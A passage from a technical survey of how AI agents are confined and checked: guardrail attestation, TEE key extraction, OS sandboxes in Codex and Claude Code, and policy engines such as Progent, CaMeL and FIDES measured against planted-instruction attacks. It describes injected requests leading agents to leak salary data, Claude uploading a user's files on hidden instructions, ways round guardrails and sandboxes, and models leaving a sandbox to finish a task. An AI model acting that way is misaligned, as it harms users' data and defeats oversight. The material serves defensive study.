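| Notarised web session | Requests to an API and its answers | The notary and the API provider | 1.2 to 1.8 times as long for the first call, 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd |
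| Zero-knowledge proof | Each step of the agent's own program | The cryptography and the proving software | 38–40 seconds to prove a turn, under 0.1 seconds to check it |

The tests used different machines and tasks, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Generating a zero-knowledge proof for each turn is currently too slow for conversation but might suit a rare, valuable transaction. An agent can combine methods, but Grigor and colleagues show that an attacker who can break any one part can break the combined proof. For example, if B notarises its calls to the model but nobody can check its web searches, B's company can still feed the model false search results.

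### Proving that a safety filter ran

B's company may refuse to publish B's program because its prompts are valuable. A's firm then can't work out what the program's hash means. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only a public part of the system. That part contains a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's responses and, where needed, its inputs and tool calls. Their system, proof-of-guardrail, works as follows:

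1. The TEE loads and hashes the public program, which contains the guardrail.
2. That program loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure.
3. A user sends a message, x. The program runs the agent, applies the guardrail and returns a response, r.
4. The hardware signs the program's hash together with Hash(x, r).

The user can compute both hashes from the public code, the message and the response. If they match and the signature is valid, the stated guardrail ran on this exchange. The researchers changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed evidence in 100 and the response in 100, and verification caught every change. Like Liu and Yu's trials with altered chains, these trials mainly test the implementation for errors.

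A dishonest developer can get around the guardrail without tampering. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can test harmful responses on a private copy until one gets through, then have the agent use the same wording. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives false advice along with a valid proof. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the public program to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to text that can't run as code. Any special tools B needs would then have to be in the public part, which B's company may not want.

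The guardrail can also fail without any trickery. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. It ran on an outside service, which users also had to trust. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false claims, but its checks took about 20 seconds on average inside the TEE.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. It helps most when a company promises a filter but forgets to switch it on, or quietly drops it to save money. If B's company wanted to deceive A, it could choose a weak guardrail or learn to get around a good one. The researchers therefore advise users to ask for proofs only for guardrails that outside experts have tested.

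### When the host can open the machine

TEE evidence depends on the signing key staying inside the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys. The attacker needs physical access to the server and a device made from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines that still had trusted status. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's protected mode for graphics processors.

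TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier physical attack by the same researchers on Intel's SGX. WireTap could recover some of the data that SGX keeps encrypted in memory, but only on third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on servers with the newer DDR5, including Intel's Xeon 6, so replacing old machines doesn't solve the problem.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel wrote in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

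With a stolen attestation key, B's company could sign evidence for the expected program while running something else. The signature, nonce and hash would all pass A's checks. The company might also be able to read whatever A sent expecting the TEE to hide it. Forough and colleagues describe a dishonest operator as the main adversary that TEEs are meant to defeat, but treat invasive physical attacks as a remaining risk. That risk is hard to dismiss here, because a company that owns its servers can open them at any time.

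TEEs still protect against people who can't touch the machine, such as an intruder on the network or an administrator without access to the server room. If B's company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, the company would have trouble attaching a device to them. A's company would then rely on the provider's locks and staff as well as the processor.

The firm would also have to check that the evidence came from that provider's machines, since someone with a stolen key could produce it elsewhere. To guard against this, the firm could accept evidence only from particular machines, as Birkholz and colleagues describe, instead of from every machine the manufacturer vouches for. Amazon's TEE, which Jin and colleagues used, makes this simpler because Amazon both runs the machines and vouches for the evidence, but A's firm then has to trust Amazon for both.

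TEE.fail doesn't affect zero-knowledge proofs or an ordinary notary, because neither depends on keeping a secret inside a processor. Grigor and colleagues also tested a notary inside a TEE, which took about 12% longer over 32 rounds. If someone broke that TEE, the notary's operator could forge records, as any dishonest notary could, but still couldn't read the conversations, which a broken TEE relay would expose.

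## Operating-system sandboxes for agents

Attestation helps A's firm judge a machine it doesn't own, but agent C runs on the firm's own machine, so the firm can restrict it directly. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data, and a sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these calls.

### The Linux mechanisms

Linux has no single sandbox feature. Developers combine several kernel features that restrict different things.

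A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the machine. In a separate mount namespace, C's commands might have a file tree with the product's code but no personnel folder, and some of its folders can be read-only. A separate network namespace can have no outside connection at all. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, create namespaces on Linux with bubblewrap, an open-source tool that doesn't need administrator rights. By default, recent versions of Ubuntu block programs from creating namespaces without those rights. Anthropic has users lift the restriction for bubblewrap alone, while OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, includes a command that lifts it for every program on the machine.

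Control groups limit resources such as memory, processor time and the number of processes. They can keep a runaway test from freezing the machine, but they do not restrict which files it reads.

A seccomp filter is a list of rules that the kernel applies at the start of every system call. It can refuse whole kinds of call, such as those that open internet connections, but it sees a call's arguments only as raw numbers. When a program opens a file, the filter receives the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself, so it can't tell one file from another.

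Landlock can make that distinction. Any process can use it to restrict itself without special privileges, as Salaün (2025) explains in *Landlock*. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a rule covers either a folder and everything in it or a TCP port, a number that identifies a service on a machine. A rule that permits port 443, the usual one for encrypted web traffic, permits it for every server. Landlock therefore can't allow the tax authority's website while blocking an attacker's. It also doesn't cover UDP, another common network protocol, as Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock*.

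### One command from the model to the kernel

Suppose a planted request has misled C, and C's model asks to run a test script that it has just changed. Besides testing, the script tries to read a login key in the employee's home folder, add a line to a file that the employee's terminal runs at startup, and connect to an outside server. The sandbox permits only the code folder and the salary file. In a sandbox that uses all the mechanisms above, this happens:

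1. The model outputs a tool call that contains the command. Nothing has run yet.
2. The harness checks the command against its own permission rules and starts a child process.
3. The child enters its namespaces, applies the Landlock rules to itself and installs the seccomp filter. Only then does it load the test script, which can't undo any of these steps.
4. Whenever the script makes a system call, the kernel applies the seccomp filter. For a file, it then looks up the name in the mount namespace and checks the ordinary file permissions and the Landlock rules.
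5. If any check fails, the kernel returns an error code. The harness passes the script's output, including any error message, back to the model.

| Attempt | Namespace | Landlock | seccomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the login key | Stops it if the home folder is missing from C's file tree | Stops it, because no rule permits reading there | Can't distinguish this file from others |
| Change the startup file | Stops it if the folder is missing or read-only | Stops it, because no rule permits writing there | Can't distinguish this file from others |
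| Connect to the server | Stops it, because there is no outside connection | Stops TCP connections to ports that no rule permits | Stops it if the filter refuses internet connections |

A product doesn't need every layer. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Codex later switched to bubblewrap with seccomp. Either combination can block both forbidden writes and forbidden connections.

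### macOS, gVisor and virtual machines

On macOS, the harness sandboxes commands with the built-in Seatbelt framework. It starts a command with a profile that lists permitted and forbidden operations, and the kernel enforces the profile on the command and every process the command starts. Claude Code's profile also blocks Apple Events, messages that let one Mac application control another, because a sandboxed command could otherwise use them to make an application outside the sandbox act for it.

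With all the mechanisms so far, C's programs still call the machine's real kernel, and a bug in that kernel could let them out. Google's gVisor puts another program between them and the kernel. This program handles most system calls itself, so fewer kinds of request reach the real kernel. Wang and Zheng note that gVisor slows some build tools and breaks others. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes using gVisor for code that Claude runs on the company's servers, where each session gets a temporary set of files.

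A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from its host. Firecracker runs stripped-down virtual machines designed to start quickly. Anthropic uses a full virtual machine for commands in Cowork, its agent for office work. The virtual machine can reach the folders that the user selects, while the user's credentials stay on the host. This isolation also prevented customers' security software from inspecting what happened inside. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

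### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

The two products start from different defaults. The Codex column describes its documentation as of June 2026, mainly OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Writing | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Reading | Permitted, but the user can block particular files | Nearly the whole computer, but the user can block particular files |
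| Network | Off | Through a proxy, with approval for each new host |
| If a command needs more access | Codex asks for approval | Claude may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The tools Claude uses to read and edit files and to fetch web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A sandbox rule that stops C's test script from reading a file therefore doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool from reading it. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program to put everything behind one boundary.

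A proxy is a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested host against a list. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a network namespace with no outside connection and gives it only a local channel to the proxy. Programs that ignore the proxy can't connect, including legitimate tools such as most database drivers. Codex has a similar proxy, but it is off by default, so turning on network access without also turning on the proxy gives commands unrestricted access.

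Both products prevent sandboxed commands from editing the agent's own settings, since such a command could loosen the sandbox for the next one. But Claude Code can still run commands outside the sandbox. If a user's rule always allows a certain command, Claude can also retry that command outside the sandbox without asking. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. Administrators can turn off these retries and make Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start.

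*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025), which announced the sandbox, said that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal a user's login keys. Under the current defaults, a sandboxed command can read those keys, so preventing theft depends on the network rules. Users can block access to the key files. They can also give commands a placeholder instead of a credential, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. A misled agent could still use the credential at those hosts, but it couldn't copy it into a report.

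Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It was concerned about approval fatigue, which South and colleagues also warn about, and found that users approved about 93% of prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users were inattentive, because most requests may have been harmless. The 84% figure, which Anthropic published without the number of users or sessions, measures interruptions, not security. It would take a separate study to learn whether users judge the remaining prompts more carefully, and whether the prompts that sandboxing removed included any they should have refused.

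### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers' own machines, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Sandlock needs no administrator rights, container images or control groups, but it won't start on Linux kernels older than 6.12.

Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that a developer can settle in advance, such as which folders a command may read. When a decision depends on what the command does, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can check the exact server that a command tries to reach, or allow web requests that read a page but block uploads. Filtering web requests this way works on encrypted traffic only if the command accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt it.

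When a supervisor approves a program's paused call to connect to an address and lets it continue, the kernel reads the address from the program's memory again. Another part of the program may have changed the address since the check, so the program could connect to one the supervisor didn't approve. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address once, checking the copy and making the connection itself.

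The supervisor can also hold a command's file changes in a separate place until the harness accepts or discards them. This doesn't extend to the network, so a sent message can't be recalled. The supervisor enforces the memory and process limits too. Wang and Zheng consider these adequate for accidents but say control groups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

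They measured Sandlock on one workstation:

| | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate with no sandbox |
| Redis database, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the rate with no sandbox |

The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox in the Redis test are within the noise. At 40 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would take more than 10 seconds of every minute, compared with about a quarter of a second for Sandlock. A harness can avoid most of this delay by reusing one container, but then files and processes left by one command can affect the next.

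The Redis test used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel mostly enforces by itself. When the supervisor had to handle every message, a round trip between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model. Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of about 30 ms for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but their benchmarks cover only Sandlock and Docker.

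Sandlock passed all ten checks of whether it allowed and refused the right actions. The checks covered simple cases, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and don't show how well it would resist a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng leave kernel bugs out of scope and recommend small virtual machines where hostile customers share hardware.

### Separate confinement for each stage

Sandlock can split a task into stages and confine each one differently. Pipes, which are one-way channels, carry each stage's output to the next. The separation is meant to keep any one stage from combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

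For the payroll update, the first stage could read B's table and explanation and output only the new rates, with no access to the network or the salary file. The second stage would run the tests with the salary file and the rates, also without network access. If the planted request misled the first stage, that stage would have no salaries to reveal.

The first stage could still choose what to send through the pipe. If it passed on the planted request along with the rates, and a language model ran the second stage, the request would reach an agent with the salary file. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what the pipe carries. The firm could require the first stage's output to be a table of numbers and reject anything else. Splitting the task also won't help if one step needs all three ingredients.

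### One sandbox for each agent or one for all

Suppose A starts a second sub-agent to download code libraries. The new sub-agent needs internet access but not the salary file, while C needs the file but not internet access. If they share one sandbox, its rules have to allow both kinds of access, and either sub-agent can then read the salaries and send them out.

| | One shared sandbox | One sandbox per agent on the same kernel | One virtual machine per agent |
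|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Each agent can reach the others' files | Separate, except for shared folders | Separate, except for shared folders |
| Credentials | Any agent can use any credential inside | Each agent can have its own | Each agent can have its own |
| Proxy | One list covers what all the agents need | Each agent can have its own list | Each agent can have its own list |
| Kernel | A bug can expose every agent | A bug can expose every agent | An attacker also has to break the hypervisor |

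A folder that C can write to and the download agent can read would allow the same leak as the folder shared with B. The firm can instead let the download agent write to a library folder that C can only read, and block the download agent from reading C's output. C may then run a malicious library, but C's sandbox still blocks the network. Shared notes need the same care. Jing and colleagues cite *Trojan Hippo*, a study by Das and colleagues in which an attacker exploited poisoned memory after the original exchange.

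Separate proxy lists also require the proxy to identify which agent is calling. In one mode, Claude Code can allow access to a host only until a single command ends. In ordinary use, an approved host stays accessible for the rest of the session, including to sub-agents if they use the same settings.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data. C and the download agent fit that description, even though both work for the same employee. Two agents that edit the same public code would gain much less from separation and would need extra steps to exchange files.

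### What a sub-agent inherits

According to the Linux kernel documentation, when a process restricts itself with Landlock, every process it starts afterwards inherits the restrictions and cannot remove them. A child process can add another layer of rules, but it can access a file only if every layer permits it. If the parent's layer permits reading the code and library folders, and the child's layer permits reading the code and personnel folders, the child can read only the code folder. Macaroons narrow permissions in the same way, but with Landlock the kernel does the checking.

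Processes started by C's sandboxed commands inherit the sandbox's restrictions, but a sub-agent usually isn't one of these processes. The harness starts it from outside the sandbox and so has to pass on the restrictions. In Claude Code, sub-agents run in the same process as the parent session and use the same sandbox settings. In Codex, they inherit the parent's policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

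An inherited policy may still give a sub-agent more access than its task requires. Codex lets developers configure a particular sub-agent as read-only, but if the user changes the permissions during a session, Codex applies the change to new sub-agents even when their own configuration differs. A reviewer configured as read-only could therefore start with full access because the user had given the parent full access.

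Background services can also let C get around its restrictions. If C can send requests to Docker's background service, it can have the service start a container with access to the whole machine. The container isn't C's child process, so C's restrictions don't apply to it. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control channel is effectively access to the host.

### Flaws in the kernel and the container software

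The software that sets up a sandbox can have flaws. Docker and many cloud services use a program called runc to set up containers, which combine namespaces, control groups and seccomp. On 5 November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) publicly disclosed three flaws in runc that could let a program escape its container. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of them to an incomplete fix for a flaw from 2019.

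CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that an attacker needs a container with custom mount settings to exploit the flaws, and that the container's build file can supply those settings. An agent that writes and builds its own container files is therefore a greater risk than one confined to a fixed container. CNCF rates two of the flaws 7.3 out of 10 for severity. The developers fixed the flaws in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, according to BeyondMachines' *Container escape vulnerabilities discovered in runC container runtime*, which also recommends user namespaces as further protection. The local sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap rather than runc, so the flaws matter mainly when a developer runs either agent inside Docker.

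Anthropic says that the established components in its products, including gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, have held up, and that the failures came from software it built around them. The company has also seen its models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

### Permitted actions that do harm

One of Anthropic's failures involved a connection that the rules allowed. A malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because Cowork needs that service to run. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

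Other permitted hosts carry the same risk. If C can reach a code-sharing site to download libraries, it may also be able to upload salaries there. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the host's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell a download from an upload. Blocking all network access prevents these uploads, but C could still leak salaries through its reports to A or through covert channels.

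Sandbox rules specify files and hosts but not purposes, so the kernel lets C read the salary file even when a planted request prompted the read. Sandlock's supervisor can use more context, for instance by cutting off the network once the tests begin. It can also flag a command by the program's name, but Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code can rename the program, so they rely on the file and connection restrictions for protection.

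### What the agent learns from a refusal

When the kernel refuses a call, it returns only an error code, which programs turn into a phrase such as "Permission denied". An agent can't tell from this phrase which rule applied or whether the employee could grant an exception. Some messages are also misleading, such as when a database program with no outside connection in Claude Code's sandbox reports "Temporary failure in name resolution", as if the network were faulty. C could waste many steps trying to repair the network, or look for another route to the same server.

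When the proxy blocks a connection, Claude Code adds the host's name to the command's result. This lets Claude ask for the right permission, but the user still has to decide whether C needs that host for its task.

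## Policy engines for agent actions

A policy engine sits between the model and its tools, so its rules can refer to named actions and their recipients as well as to files and hosts.

### From a tool call to a decision

When C's model outputs a tool call, the harness passes it to the policy engine before running anything. The engine applies its rules to the tool's name, its arguments and any context the harness supplies, such as which agent made the call. It then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person.

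Suppose C reports through a tool called send_message, and the firm wants it to report only test outcomes, and only to A. This rule uses a simplified form of the notation that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Progent*:

```
allow send_message
  when to == "agent A" and text match "^(pass|fail)$"
```

The second condition requires the whole text to be either "pass" or "fail". Now C makes two calls:

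- `send_message(to = "agent A", text = "pass")` meets both conditions, so the engine allows it.
- `send_message(to = "agent A", text = "pass, director earns 162000")` fails the second condition. No other rule covers the call, so the engine denies it.

A sandbox would have let both messages through, because C has to report to A. The engine can also give C the reason for a denial, which is more useful than the kernel's "Permission denied". By default, Progent returns the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. It can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

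The rule works only if every report goes through send_message. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an agent's MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding a few lines to the agent's code. The firm still needs the sandbox for programs that C starts with a shell command.

Matching text is also a crude way to identify files, because two different paths can lead to the same file, and a path that begins with a permitted folder can lead outside it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that first works out which object a request refers to, then checks that the operation reaches that object.

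### Four families of policy engine

| Family | Basis for the decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless rules | Fixed rules, applied to each call separately | Cedar, AgentCore Policy |
| Per-task rules | Rules for the current task or for events during it | Progent, AgentSpec |
| Information-flow control | Labels that record where data came from and who may read it | CaMeL, FIDES |
| Model judges | Another language model's assessment of the action | Task Shield |

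Cedar is an open-source rule language from Amazon. Each rule permits or forbids a principal to perform an action on a resource, sometimes under further conditions. Amazon's AgentCore Policy applies Cedar rules to the tool calls that pass through a gateway. The engine keeps no history, so the same request with the same data always gets the same decision. This also means it can't enforce "no network after reading the salary file" on its own. The harness would have to record whether C has read the file and include that fact in each request.

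Shi and colleagues argue that such languages don't suit agents, because the permissions an agent needs depend on its task and on what it learns along the way. AgentSpec partly addresses this with rules that take effect when particular events occur during a run, while Progent changes the rules themselves.

### Progent's changing permissions

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before it has read anything from outside. As tool results arrive, the model may propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that can compare logical formulas, then checks whether

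calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

The new policy takes effect automatically if the solver finds that it adds no permissions. Otherwise it needs approval. If text from B leads the model to propose that A may send files to any address, the solver finds the extra permission even though the model didn't detect the attack.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

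Both results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the policies that the language model wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewers had few to consider.

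*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver resolves this problem only if someone rejects the updates that wrongly expand permissions. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permitted calls or change only the text of a reply, for example by inserting a false tax table.

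### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it uses two models and an interpreter. The planner reads only the trusted request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the payroll update, A's program might look like this:

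```
table  = ask_agent_B("What are the new income-tax rates?")
rates  = quarantined_model("Extract the rates", table)
write_file("payroll/rates.csv", rates)
result = run_tests("payroll")
send_message("employee", result)
```

The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores B's reply in the variable `table`, which the planner never reads. The quarantined model reads the reply but has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer in `rates`. A request for salary data planted in B's reply can change the value of `rates`, but it can't add a line to the program that opens the salary file.

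Values in a fixed plan can still be unsafe, so the interpreter also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

The protection then depends on what the policy requires. In a sample plan from Nikolaou and colleagues, the quarantined model finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages, and the next line sends a message to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel could supply a different address. One of their policies prevents this by forbidding untrusted recipients, but it also blocks the plan when nobody is attacking. In a worked example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted email. An attacker might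 therefore be able to redirect the message, but couldn't change its text.

Because the whole plan exists before anything runs, a checker can examine it first. CaMeLoT, an extension to CaMeL, translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks rules such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". A monitor that watches a single run can't enforce this rule, for the same reason it can't enforce Ray's rule about payment confirmations. CaMeLoT can reject a plan in which some branch never closes the ticket, and show the planner that branch so it can repair the plan. CaMeLoT can't guarantee that the closing call will succeed, and it may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

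CaMeL works less well when untrusted data has to determine the actions. If the employee asks A to carry out the tasks in an email, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that policies are hard to apply to agents that operate a screen, because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click could open a menu or send a payment.

### FIDES labels the agent's context

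*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the agent choose one step at a time. Every message is labeled with whether it is trusted and who may read it. The context's label is the join of its messages' labels, as in Denning's lattice, so one untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted.

FIDES applies two main policies. A call with serious consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people its label lists as readers. With labels alone, an agent would soon be unable to make such calls. For example, after A read B's reply, A's context would be untrusted, and A could no longer order any change to the payroll code.

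FIDES avoids this by hiding data that would make the context's label more restrictive:

1. B's reply arrives with the label "untrusted". FIDES stores it in a variable and shows A's model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted.
2. A can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable.
3. If A needs to know whether the reply contains a complete table, it can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and then read that answer.

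In the last step, one bit of untrusted information reaches the context. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept this because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that too much can still depend on one bit. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, a false "yes" is enough to leak it. The firm therefore has to consider who may answer a question as well as how long the answer can be.

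FIDES tracks only data that moves directly, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stricter monitor would block too much, and Pandey and colleagues reason in much the same way.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. It also gives the number of successful attacks in separate runs, counted after the researchers reviewed them by hand.

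| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The zeros mean that no attack broke the policies, but the benchmark's own scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES. One reason the researchers gave for excluding such cases was that the policies permitted the attack's goal, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used, whereas a firm has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

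Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues respond that many of the failures were intended. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on data the agent finds, and some of these tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

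### LACUNA checks code before it runs

Some agents write whole programs instead of single tool calls. In LACUNA, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), the developer's program specifies the type of result required, and the model writes Scala code to produce it. A compiler checks all of the code before any of it runs. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. Many systems would detect the mistake only after changing the balance. LACUNA rejects the code before the balance changes and sends the compiler's errors back to the model.

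An optional Scala feature also limits what the code can reach. A file or network connection becomes a capability, much as in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, which code can use only if the surrounding program provides it. If C's code gets the salary file but no network connection, a version that tries to send the salaries won't compile. This protection relies on a safe mode that forbids language features capable of bypassing the check.

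Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against LACUNA and compared the results with those that CaMeL's developers had published:

| | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks out of 949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
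| LACUNA, o4-mini | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

Both designs stopped nearly every attack. The share of tasks they completed varied much more, and CaMeL's travel results show that this share can depend strongly on the model. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many fewer tasks an agent completes under either design.

Zhao and colleagues link the successful attacks to the method's inability to stop a misled model from misusing a capability that its task requires. Well-typed code can also do the wrong thing. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, LACUNA completed 76.0%, compared with 90.0% for the same model making ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but a gap of 14 percentage points would matter to most businesses.

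### Language models as judges

The last family uses a model to judge whether an action looks acceptable. Task Shield, for example, checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. A model used as a judge can handle situations that no rule covers. It might recognise a salary in C's report however C phrased it, whereas a rule that looks for digits would miss "a hundred and sixty-two thousand".

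The main objection is that a judge can make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if it reads the attacker's text. It can also miss leaks that can be seen only by comparing two runs, as in Pandey and colleagues' tests. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors trained to find injected instructions in tool results, and found many misses and false alarms on AgentDojo. Zhou and Zhang note that even an accurate judgment of relevance doesn't establish permission. For example, sending B the salary file might help B prepare a better table, even though B has no right to the file.

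Designers respond by limiting what the judge decides. Janus, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, applies fixed rules first and passes only the remaining calls to a model, which can consult the user. Combining rules with a model's own resistance to injection also helps. In Shi and colleagues' tests on agents running Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

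### Who writes the rules, and which rule wins

A firm's administrators, an agent's developers, its users and a language model may all write rules, and each has different information. When Progent failed on ASB, the attackers' tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The model that wrote the policies couldn't distinguish them, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could without knowing which tools to trust. When they added that kind of information by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

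Handwritten rules can be brittle. The "pass" or "fail" rule would also block "2 tests failed", which A may need to decide what to do next. Shi and colleagues propose telling the agent why the engine refused, so that it can try again within the rules. This helps if C can send "fail" instead. If A needs the number, someone has to change the rule.

A set of rules can also match a plan exactly and still allow too much. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that sends them to an outside service. The second plan requires every permission in its rules, but the task can be done without sending the records out. In the payroll example, C might be able to run the tests on invented salaries without opening the real file.

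Cedar and Progent both let a matching "forbid" rule override any "allow" rule, and both deny a call that no rule covers. Progent also supports layers, so that a company's rules take priority over those for a single task. If the top layer has no rule about a call, the next layer can allow it, so the algorithm doesn't support Shi and colleagues' statement that the combined layers never allow more than the top layer does. The company therefore has to write its limits as explicit "forbid" rules. An "allow" in the top layer is also final, so a company rule that lets agents read any file would override a task rule that protects the salary file.

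### Passing rules to sub-agents

The simplest way to cover several agents is to put one policy around all of them. Shi and colleagues used Progent to do this for a coordinator with six specialist sub-agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. They considered a single policy suitable because all the agents worked for the same user. Agents with different owners or very different permissions need separate policies, and then the messages between them become a weak point.

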